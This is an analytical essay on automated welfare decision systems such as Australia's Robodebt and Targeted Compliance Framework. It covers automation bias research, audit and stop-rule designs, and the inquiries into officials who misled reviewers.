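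About four in five of the scheme's reviews came after these changes began, under the versions with more staff. The Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews before 2017, then 681,292 under the EIC and 247,459 under CUPI.

Those staff could give people more time, enter their payslips and remove the penalty. According to the Australian Unemployed Workers' Union's *Employment Income Confirmation* (2018), they could also request records for someone with a good reason for not getting them, such as a person who would be unsafe contacting a former employer. But Manthorpe found that DHS used its information-gathering powers only about 570 times between April 2017 and December 2018. From February 2017 to October 2018 it completed 253,394 reviews that ended in a debt, so it used the powers roughly once for every 450 debts, though the periods don't match exactly.

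The two phone calls were not a review either, because the officer's job was to explain the process and encourage the person to find payslips. If nobody answered, the officer learned nothing about the person's earnings, and DHS could go ahead with the averaged figure. The procedures Manthorpe describes do not seem to have allowed an officer to drop a case on the grounds that the averaged figure proved nothing.

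Officers also missed evidence that DHS already had. On 23 November 2016, one of them reassessed the case of Ms H, the woman whose true end date was already in Centrelink's records, and still decided that she had worked all year. DHS wrote to tell her that the review was complete and she did not need to do anything. Nine days after the decision, a debt collector demanded the full amount. DHS later introduced a process for staff to search its records for facts it had already verified, which would probably have prevented this mistake.

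Officers who heard formal appeals also had trouble. Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the royal commission that the debt team used to explain each debt, but that these explanations were missing under Robodebt. The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that he also said staff got no training in how to review averaged debts. Officers have little reason to look hard for the system's mistakes if they expect to be punished for questioning it. InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions ‘bizarre, magical’* (2023) describes another staff member who reported being disciplined for raising customers' concerns with management.

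### MiDAS in Michigan

An American system allows a rough comparison between automatic decisions and those involving staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The software checked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported, then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), people had ten days to answer, and the agency treated a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty could be four times the sum in dispute. Claimants' lawsuits alleged that the agency spread quarterly earnings evenly over weeks, much as DHS spread yearly earnings over fortnights.

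The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from this period. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018):

| Who made the finding | Number of findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong accusations. Wrong here means that the agency should not have found fraud, though some of the people accused may still have been overpaid by mistake. The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings.

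Staff may not have caused the halving of the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and "some staff involvement" might mean anything from a full investigation to a few keystrokes. The 44 per cent error rate also does not show that the staff were careless. Suppose they had received 1,000 accusations from the software, 850 of them false, and had rejected 732 of the false ones while keeping all the true ones. They would have caught 86 per cent of the errors, but 118 of the remaining 268 accusations, or 44 per cent, would still have been false. Judging the staff would require knowing how many accusations they rejected, and the table covers only those that went through.

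The example does show that even diligent reviewers can't rescue software this bad. Nearly half the people they accused would still have been innocent.

### Experiments with wrong advice

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's advice despite having good reason to doubt it. Some recent experiments are discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's suggestions. Half the doctors saw only correct suggestions, while the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent, although all the doctors had been trained to use AI critically.

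*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed the advice as often when the system discriminated as when it was programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

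Neither experiment involved welfare officials. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), however, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who made a staffing decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This suggests that the problem may have less to do with machines than with giving busy people a ready-made answer.

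The most encouraging evidence comes from call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

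The screeners' access to other information probably made the difference. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could seem out of place. A Robodebt officer who had only the ATO figure had no such basis for doubt. If that is right, showing reviewers independent evidence should help more than telling them to be sceptical. Letting them experiment with the system might also help. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes that people affected by a decision should be able to change the inputs and see whether the result changes. A reviewer who could have changed the job dates in Ms H's case would quickly have seen why she had a debt.

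### The aged care assessment tool

Australia is now arguing about whether staff should be able to overrule another automated system, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Since November 2025, the IAT has determined how much government-funded help older people receive under the Support at Home program. A trained assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and software assigns one of eight funding levels. The health department insists that the process is rule-based and not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), but that makes little difference to whether the levels are right.

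Formally, officials called assessment delegates decide the level, but they must use the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe, according to an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). These rules give the IAT a much stronger legal basis than DHS had for averaging, which had no such rules. But they also mean that the official who signs the decision can't override a result that looks wrong.

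The government originally planned to let assessors override the algorithm's result. Guidance from May 2025 still told assessors that they could accept or adjust the result, but a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove this power was made before the 2024–25 budget (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic). After the launch, some people got a lower level of support than they already had. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm relied on assessors' input and did not replace it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

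The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, in The Medical Republic, reports that experts consider this a workaround. An assessor who mistakenly recorded that someone could shower alone can now correct the entry. But if every entry is accurate and the level is still too low, the assessor can only escalate the case, an option Liao describes on the website Aged Care Guide, or change answers until the level rises. Changing accurate answers would spoil the records needed to check whether the rules work. As of mid-2026, assessors still could not override the result, though a private member's bill introduced in June would let them (HelloCare, 2026).

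A reasonable argument for the ban is that if assessors can change the level, two people with the same needs may get different amounts because one assessor is more generous or one family more insistent. The department could measure which problem is worse without changing the law. It could ask assessors to record the level they would choose before they see the software's answer, then have independent clinicians decide a random sample of the disagreements. If the clinicians mostly agreed with the assessors, that would be a strong argument for restoring the override.

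### Which cases staff should see

An agency can usually close a case in the person's favour without an officer reviewing it, because a mistake costs the government some money but nobody is billed for a debt they don't owe. DHS eventually did this. In 2018 it tested a tool on 2,155 reviews, and the tool correctly predicted 93 per cent of those that ended without a debt. Between July and December that year, DHS closed about 67,000 cases without contacting the recipients.

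An officer should examine the fortnightly evidence for a proposed debt before the agency sends it. An internal document on the freedom-of-information website Right to Know, apparently from Services Australia, records that staff took an average of between 1 hour 31 minutes and 4 hours 33 minutes to investigate and recalculate an old debt by hand, depending on the type of case. At those speeds, the 783,000 reviews DHS planned for 2016–17 would have needed roughly 700 to 2,100 full-time staff if every one had required a full recalculation. DHS did later hire 1,500 people.

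The same document reports that checkers went over 506 of the staff's recalculations and found only 62 per cent accurate. The agency therefore has to test its reviewers as well as its software.

### Testing reviewers with inserted errors

Airports already do something similar. Software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and the airport records whether the screener notices. For a welfare system, the test might go like this:

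1. Take closed cases in which payslips have established the correct answer. In some of them, insert an error of a kind the system is known to make, such as a wrong end date, an employer counted twice or averaged income in place of real earnings. Leave the others correct.
2. Mix these cases into the officers' ordinary work without marking them, and block any letters or debts that would result. Tell staff in general terms that the agency does this.
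3. Count an error as caught only if the officer changes the result in the system. A note on the file is not enough.
4. Record the minutes spent on each case, and how often officers wrongly change a correct result.
5. For a random half of the cases, hide the software's answer until the officer has worked out their own. If officers catch many more errors this way, they should always work in that order.

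Errors inserted to test reviewers should be rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A test in which every second case is wrong would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. Officers may also become less alert as the software improves, because errors will be rarer.

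The results show whether review is good enough. Suppose a fraction *e* of the debts the software proposes are false, and officers catch a fraction *c* of those while leaving the true debts alone. The share of false debts among those the agency sends out is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *ec*)

If one proposed debt in five is false and officers catch 60 per cent of the false ones, about 9 per cent of the debts sent out are false. Officers would have to catch 96 per cent to meet the 1 per cent limit suggested earlier for a pilot. If only one proposed debt in 50 is false, they can meet that limit by catching about half.

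The agency should also compare the test results with officers' decisions in ordinary work. If the pilot found that 20 per cent of proposed debts were false, and officers catch 80 per cent of inserted errors, they should be cancelling about 16 per cent of the debts they review. If they cancel only 1 per cent, either the software has improved greatly since the pilot or officers are approving most debts with little checking.

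The agency can use the minutes recorded in step 4 to work out how many officers it needs. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed debts are false, and officers catch 55 per cent of errors when they have half an hour per case but 90 per cent when they have an hour and a half. The share of false debts among those sent out would be 2.3 per cent with the shorter review, which is over the limit, and about 0.5 per cent with the longer one. Reviewing 100,000 proposed debts for an hour and a half each takes 150,000 hours, or about 87 full-time officers for a year. An agency that can pay for only 29 officers should propose a third as many debts and give each one an hour and a half.

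## Measuring errors after launch and stopping the system

Inserted errors only test whether officers catch faults the agency already knows about, so the agency also has to keep checking real decisions after launch to find others. DHS seems not to have regularly checked random samples of Robodebt's debts, so it heard about errors mainly from people who noticed one and had the means to object.

### Warnings from late 2016

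| Signal | What it showed | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Wrong debts with traceable causes, such as the wrong dates for a job | DHS, its minister and the Ombudsman | DHS corrected individual debts, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry |
| Debts reduced on review | Six debts that the Ombudsman examined fell from $20,597 to $1,717 in total | DHS's review staff | They recalculated each debt, but DHS did not model how many others were too high |
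| Tribunal rulings | Averaged ATO data did not prove a debt, in about 29 cases by 30 May 2017 | DHS, as the losing party | DHS accepted each ruling and went on averaging |
| Staff reports | Officers couldn't find the information they needed, and the software counted some income twice | Managers and, in January 2017, the head of DHS | DHS publicly denied some of the faults while adding a manual check |
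| Press and social media | Many people had demonstrably wrong debts, and some first heard of them from a collector | Ministers and the public | Ministers defended the scheme, and DHS then paused it |

These warnings were mostly accurate. But nobody could tell from them whether there were hundreds of false debts or hundreds of thousands, so DHS could fix each case raised and treat it as an exception. Carney writes that ministers deflected pressure from social media campaigns such as #NotMyDebt.

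The warnings also came late. If a random check had stopped the scheme six weeks before the January pause, DHS would have sent up to 120,000 fewer letters, at 20,000 a week.

### Why appeals cannot measure error

The scheme raised 794,000 debts, by Carney's count. Roughly 400 of them, or about one in 2,000, reached outside review. (Services Australia's smaller count of 525,648 averaged debts would make it about one in 1,300, which doesn't affect the argument.)

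Suppose the reviewers found 300 of those 400 debts wrong. The other 793,600 of the 794,000 debts could all be right or all be wrong, so the scheme's overall error rate could be anything from 0.04 to 99.99 per cent. The 75 per cent rate among reviewed debts may not hold for the other debts, because people who appeal are unusual. They know about the debt, realise they can challenge it, and have the time and records to do so. Someone who never got the letter can't appeal until they learn of the debt from a debt collector.

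Changes in the number of appeals are also hard to interpret. If an agency halves the number of false debts, but its clearer letters make people with a false debt twice as likely to appeal, the number of appeals stays the same.

A random audit avoids this problem because every debt has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone objects to it. By the same arithmetic as for a pilot, if one debt in five is false, an audit of 30 random debts has a more than 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one false debt. Before 2015, DHS staff investigated about 80 mismatches every working day, so auditing 30 debts would have added little to their work.

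Appeals still help identify what is wrong, even though they can't show how often it happens. A single well-reasoned ruling can reveal a legal fault that affects every case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia and DSS each have a system for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions, so that others with the same problem could find them.

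### The pause of January 2017

DHS used the pause to start fixing what people were complaining about most: the website, the letters, the short deadline and the automatic penalty.

None of this changed the calculation. After the pause, the woman in the earlier example would have had a better chance of hearing about the review and correcting the dates of her job. But if she couldn't find her payslips from 2012, she could still have ended up with a false debt of $5,233.80.

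The scheme resumed because the budget still included the savings, and neither DSS's new legal opinion nor the Ombudsman's April report prevented this. A pause does little good unless someone has written down the conditions for ending it, and DHS doesn't seem to have set an error rate that the scheme had to meet before it could restart. Fixing the website and the letters was therefore enough, and very roughly 330,000 more averaged debts followed.

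### Recording how each debt was calculated

Robodebt's software had not recorded which debts used averaging, so staff later had to find them by hand among about 750,000 debts. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 125,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 73 people.

An agency can avoid this by tagging each case when the software makes the decision. The tag should record:

- the version of the software and of the law it applied;
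- the source of every income figure, for example a payslip, the recipient or an average;
- any default the software used because something was missing, such as a full year for unknown job dates;
- whether an officer changed anything, and what.

With these tags, staff could have listed every averaged debt and stopped collecting all of them within a day. They could also have audited a separate sample of averaged debts in 2016 and compared its error rate with that of debts calculated from payslips.

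### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Another Australian welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), made unlawful decisions for more than two years, before and after the royal commission reported. The TCF has penalised unemployed people on benefits since July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it, Services Australia decides on financial penalties, and private companies called providers supervise most of the jobseekers.

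In return for benefits, jobseekers must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happens if they don't. A provider gives the person a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements, and if so, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure costs them one week's benefit and the second, two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, so they go four weeks without it and have to reapply.

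Before each of these penalties, an official at Services Australia had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that a person had no excuse for a third failure, the software cancelled the payment automatically. The law required this until 8 April 2022, when Parliament amended the Act to say that the department's secretary "may", rather than "must", reduce or cancel the payment. Officials then also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate in the person's circumstances, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon.

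Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that they had no reasonable excuse, and officials did not consider the new question either. By July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments through 985 unlawful decisions, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, compared with about 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

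### Why the checks missed it

DEWR thought the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and called a meeting about the bill "critically important". DEWR replied that no processes would change, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again.

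Both agencies had quality checks, but these could not have found the fault. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, which were out of date. Services Australia checked officials' decisions on the assumption that the automatic step was lawful. It investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 per cent of them, so its staff were willing to overturn a provider's decision. But they were asking whether the person had an excuse, and the software skipped the next question. Even a random audit would have missed the fault if the auditors had worked from the agency's manual instead of the Act.

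DEWR learned of the problem by chance in September 2023, two months after the royal commission reported, when outside lawyers noticed it while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the 985 decisions were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought it should have acted quickly once it had the draft. The royal commission's three-month limit on leaving legal advice in draft would not have helped, because it was meant for DSS and Services Australia.

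Another 45 people lost their payments after the pause began because DEWR had paused cancellations under only one section of the Act, and the software was also cancelling payments under another. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation.

The software had at least five coding faults as well:

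| Found | Fault | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165, together with the next fault |
| June 2021 | The same, after a change of policy | See above |
| February 2024 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone after a demerit was removed | 73 |
| May 2024 | Put people in the Penalty Zone before their assessment was finished | 88 |
| September 2024 | Gave people two days too few to get back in touch | Under investigation in November 2024 |

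DEWR did not release fixes for the first two faults until August and September 2023, more than three years after it found the first one. Those fixes caused the third fault. The consulting firm Deloitte finished a review in June 2025 and could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It found that changes to the system had unexpected consequences and that the system's logic did not match the policy or the law.

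### Compensation and the restart

DEWR stopped the cancellations in July 2024 without announcing it, and first wrote to the people affected in June 2025. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit. People it turned down could send more information. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make another claim.

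DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme requires it to establish what each person actually lost. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments lawfully. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the approach unfair because it made people find evidence about events up to three years old to correct the department's own mistake. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. The government had been more generous over Robodebt, when it refunded averaged debts without first working out which recipients had really been overpaid.

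DEWR accepted these recommendations. By then, according to its list of paused provisions, it had already paused three more kinds of penalty in March and July 2025. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said that the failures behind the March pauses affected more than 10,000 people. Providers could still suspend payments. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence*, counted nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people with requirements to meet.

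Two parts of the framework restarted on 26 October 2026. DEWR can again cancel the payments of people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to, and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR expects the other paused penalties to return in early 2027, and the government has promised that people will be involved in key parts of those decisions. DEWR is also inviting more people to claim compensation for incorrect cancellations, now including non-financial losses. In 2022, Parliament required the department to adopt safeguards called the Digital Protections Framework, but it is still a draft.

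The restart matters more than the 964 earlier cases might suggest. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that the four-week rule led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. If 1 per cent of a similar number were wrong after the restart, 800 people a year would lose their income by mistake.

This time, penalties were to resume only once Duggan, the head of DEWR, was satisfied that the decisions and software would comply with the law. His *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* also says that the October date depended on successful testing, but it doesn't give a maximum error rate for the system. Welfare organisations on DEWR's advisory group objected to the restart because they still had unanswered questions. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume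 amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that campaigners responded by publishing a guide to help recipients protect themselves. DEWR could answer some of the objections by publishing its test results.

### Weekly audits and a stop rule

An agency could run the 30-case audit every week. Staff would draw the cases at random from that week's decisions, including those nobody had disputed, and work out the correct answer from pay records and the Act. This work would take four officers if each case took about four and a half hours, the slowest speed recorded for recalculating old debts. The audits would also help detect drift in a system that learns from data.

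The agency also needs a stop rule, which sets in advance the level of error at which it will pause the system. Stopping after a single false debt would cause too many false alarms, as the table shows.

| True share of false debts | Chance of at least one in 30 | Chance of at least two in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 26 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 79 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent |

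If the agency stops whenever it finds two or more false debts in a week's sample, a system that just meets the 1 per cent limit suggested earlier will trigger a pause about twice a year. A system with 5 per cent false debts has about a 91 per cent chance of triggering one within four weeks, and one with 20 per cent will almost certainly do so in the first week. During a pause, staff can check another few hundred cases to see whether the result was bad luck. Pay records take time to arrive, so the agency should start with a small number of decisions each week. At 20,000 letters a week, it would send another 60,000 during a three-week wait for records.

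A named official should own the rule and have the power to stop the system without a minister's permission. That official should not be responsible for delivering the savings. A tribunal ruling against the method should also trigger a pause, as should legal advice, even in draft, that the method is probably unlawful. To prevent another ten-month delay, the system should stop unless the official signs a statement within two working days explaining why it is safe to continue.

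Everyone also has to know what stopping the system means. For software that pays benefits, the safe state is to keep paying while staff investigate. The system's owner needs a list of every way the software can take money from someone. Such a list might have protected the 45 people whose payments DEWR cancelled after its first pause. In December 2025, DEWR was still holding back the TCF cancellations manually, so it would be sensible to build an off switch and test it before launch.

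Stopping the system will delay repayment by some people who really owe money, and a few of them may become impossible to trace. But the government can still collect a valid debt after a month's pause, whereas someone who loses four weeks' income may be evicted before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Retesting after every change

The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes official guidance that agencies should test an automated system against the legislation each time they modify it, and keep monitoring it throughout its life. The TCF suggests that a change in the law should count as a modification even if nobody edits the code.

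The list of steps and legal provisions from the first check makes this practical. When Parliament amends a section, the agency looks up every step that relies on it, asks a lawyer what the new wording requires and updates the invented cases. In April 2022, one such case could have been a person in the Penalty Zone who missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but arrived that afternoon. Automatic cancellation was the correct result under the old law, but under the new one the software should have stopped and waited for an official to decide. A tester who ran this case would have seen immediately that the software did not stop.

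After a code change, the tester should rerun all the test cases, not only those that involve the fault. The fix for the first two TCF errors went wrong when someone had a demerit removed, a situation that a test of the original problem might never have covered.

### Disputes and refunds

An agency should stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, as the royal commission recommended, and the software should do this automatically. If an officer has to remember to tell the debt collector, some people will go on paying. An agency should also hear from people before penalising them. In the Penalty Zone, the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) suspended payments automatically before people could explain themselves, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended first giving them time to respond, ideally five days.

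The agency should also rehearse a refund before launch. Robodebt's refunds began about eight months after the government gave up averaging, and DEWR took eleven months even to write to the people whose payments it had wrongly cancelled. A rehearsal might go like this:

1. Choose one rule in the software and pretend that a court has just declared it unlawful.
2. Use the case tags to list everyone affected, then check a random sample of cases outside the list for any it missed.
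3. Stop all letters, deductions and debt collection in those cases.
4. Calculate what the agency owes each person, including any penalty and any tax refund it took.
5. Prepare a letter that gives the date of the decision, the mistake, the amount and how the agency worked it out, and test it on a few recipients.
6. Record how long each step took and which people the agency could not find or pay.

The agency should return the money it took or withheld, without waiting for people to claim it, and then ask them once about any other losses. The agency would sometimes pay someone who would have lost the money under a lawful decision. At an average of $1,445 each, paying the 300 or so people DEWR initially turned down would have cost about $450,000, and none of them would have had to prove what happened three years earlier.

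## Independent checks, and why they failed for Robodebt

An agency that tests its own system can withhold the results, so it matters whether outsiders can obtain them. Between 2015 and 2017, a Cabinet committee, the Ombudsman and the consulting firm PwC all examined Robodebt. Any of them might have stopped it or changed it substantially, but none obtained a figure for how many averaged debts were wrong.

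### The 2015 Cabinet submission

The Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers who decide what goes into the budget, had to consider whether to fund the scheme. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that ministers with this workload had to rely on the Department of Finance's briefs and on a checklist in each proposal, which was supposed to show whether the proposal needed legislation. Robodebt did need legislation, but its checklist did not show this.

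DSS should have caught this before the papers reached ministers. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had insisted on no averaging and no change to how income was assessed. On 27 February 2015 Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for compliance, met two DSS officials and told them that DHS would not use averaging. He also removed averaging from the draft proposal and added an assurance that DHS would not change how it assessed income. The commission found that he knew all along that averaging was central to the scheme.

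Withnell's deception doesn't fully explain why DSS gave way. By the time the committee approved the scheme on 25 March, several DSS officials knew that DHS would average the income of people who did not reply. The commission concluded that some of them, or perhaps more senior colleagues, had accepted DHS's argument that this averaging was no different in principle from what DHS had always done. Wilson may still have believed there would be no averaging, and the proposal the committee approved did not mention it.

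### The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry

The Ombudsman began an inquiry on his own initiative in January 2017, after the first wave of bad press. A DHS official who attended the planning meeting on 16 January wrote that the Ombudsman's staff were comfortable with the policy and would look at how DHS had carried it out. But they soon asked about the law as well.

DHS first sent the Ombudsman's office legal advice about its process, but none of it dealt with averaging as a way of calculating income. On 19 February the office asked DSS for any advice it had on averaging, past or present. DSS's lawyers told the policy staff that the unfavourable 2014 advice and the favourable 2017 advice both fell within the request, but left them to decide what to send. On 23 February DSS sent only the 2017 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had probably removed the 2014 advice, and she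 conceded that she probably had.

DHS had already given the Ombudsman's staff the February 2015 brief to ministers, which mentioned DSS's view that the law would have to change. The day after receiving the incomplete reply, the staff asked for the advice behind that view. On 1 March DSS sent both pieces of advice with an explanation, approved by Wilson, that DHS had adjusted its process to meet DSS's concerns and so no longer needed legislation. DHS had not adjusted its process in response to those concerns, and the commission found that Wilson knew the explanation was misleading.

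Yet the deception doesn't seem to have stopped the Ombudsman's staff from reaching the right answer. In an appendix to their draft report, dated 10 March, they described accurately how the system averaged income, set out the method's defects and concluded that the law did not authorise it. The office removed the appendix before publishing the report in April. The commission found no explanation for the removal.

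DHS had meanwhile been trying to influence the text. When the Ombudsman's office sent an outline for comment on 30 January, a DHS official told colleagues they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report", because the office was short of time and could copy and paste their wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", especially the sections on accuracy and fairness. Letting an agency correct factual mistakes in a draft is sensible, but the Ombudsman should publish the agency's comments alongside the report so readers can see what changes it requested.

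According to Carney, the royal commission found a culture of "keeping in with government" at the Ombudsman's office, which left strong powers unused. For instance, the office asked DSS for the advice informally. A DSS lawyer noted at the time that the Ombudsman could issue a formal notice, which would leave DSS very few grounds for withholding anything.

The office could also have estimated the error rate itself. Its staff could have drawn 100 averaged debts at random, obtained the pay records and recalculated each debt. At about four and a half hours per debt, three people could have finished the recalculations in roughly four weeks once the records arrived. If 20 of the 100 people had owed nothing, the true share among everyone with an averaged debt would probably have been between 12 and 28 per cent. The office would have found it difficult to publish that figure and still call the debts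 accurate on the available information.

### The PwC review

In February 2017, DHS hired PwC for $853,859 before tax to review its compliance work. PwC planned to ask about the legal basis of DHS's rules, but its task did not include checking whether averaging produced correct debts. Jason McNamara, the DHS official who mostly decided what PwC would do, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he was buying "arms, legs and brains" more than outputs.

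The consultants worked in DHS's offices, close to McNamara and the deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly. Golightly repeatedly asked for changes to the slides they were preparing for the minister's office. She asked them to state clearly that doing the reviews online was still the right approach, if that was PwC's view, and PwC agreed to add this. On 28 April a PwC partner, Shane West, questioned how far PwC was "selling the message of Malisa" instead of presenting its own analysis.

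By the end of May PwC had a 106-page draft. Its consultants thought that the intent of the budget measures was sound, but that DHS needed to redesign how it carried them out and revise the savings it had promised. West had written in March that DHS expected to miss its savings targets by a wide margin.

PwC never delivered the report, but DHS asked for the final invoice and paid the full fee. Neither organisation has a written record of why. The royal commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, told PwC not to provide a written report so that the Ombudsman would not discover the scheme was unlawful, but the anti-corruption commission did not find that she had engaged in corrupt conduct.

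Even if PwC had delivered its report, it would not have revealed how many debts were false, because nobody had asked PwC to find out. But the revised savings figures might have mattered more to ministers than complaints about fairness, since the scheme was meant to save money. When an agency commissions an outside review, it should publish the questions at the start and promise to publish the answers. Readers could then see that nobody was checking the debts, and they would notice if the report never appeared.

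### The anti-corruption findings

In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the anti-corruption commission found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided they should be investigated. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the investigation and heard from the six and 33 other witnesses in private.

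She published her findings in March 2026:

| Person | Role at the time | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, DHS | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading DSS officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, DSS | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading or attempting to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert | Group manager, DSS | No corrupt conduct |
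| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, DHS | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, DHS | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | No corrupt conduct |

Kilgour's findings against Withnell and Wilson were limited. She was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because he might by then have accepted his colleagues' view that the scheme needed no legislation. She found that Wilson misled the Ombudsman in the written replies that followed the January 2017 planning meeting, but not at the meeting itself. She cleared Morrison because a minister in his position was expected to rely on his departments and the Cabinet process, and she accepted his evidence that he had not asked officials to find a way around legislation.

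Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission explains in its summary, the key admissions they made in the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. Without those admissions, she thought there was too little evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Her findings needed only to meet the lower civil standard, the balance of probabilities. She also agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme, but noted that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

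Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, the ministers responsible for the government's response, said in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that they would now table the sealed chapter.

Kilgour thought the best protection against a repeat would be a formal opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to the Cabinet proposal. She made no new recommendations, because the government had told her that the royal commission's recommendations on Cabinet proposals (15.1 to 15.5) and on the Ombudsman (21.1 to 21.5) were already in place.

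As worded, none of recommendations 15.1 to 15.5 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme requires an agency to get a legal opinion. They deal only with advice that already exists, so a team that never asks a lawyer has no advice to attach.

### Would officials have ignored better tests?

The strongest objection to drawing lessons about testing from Robodebt is that testing was not the problem. Paul Henman made this argument in a 2025 article, *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots*, whose subtitle says Robodebt was not a "techno-failure". Carney places him among scholars who blame a public service too eager to please ministers. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* makes the related argument that senior officials on fixed-term contracts fear for their jobs, while ministers can escape blame by saying that nobody advised them.

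A lot of evidence supports this view. DHS had a written legal objection before the scheme began, alarming results from its pilot, and repeated tribunal rulings against its method, but it carried on. It might also have carried on after a bad result from a better pilot.

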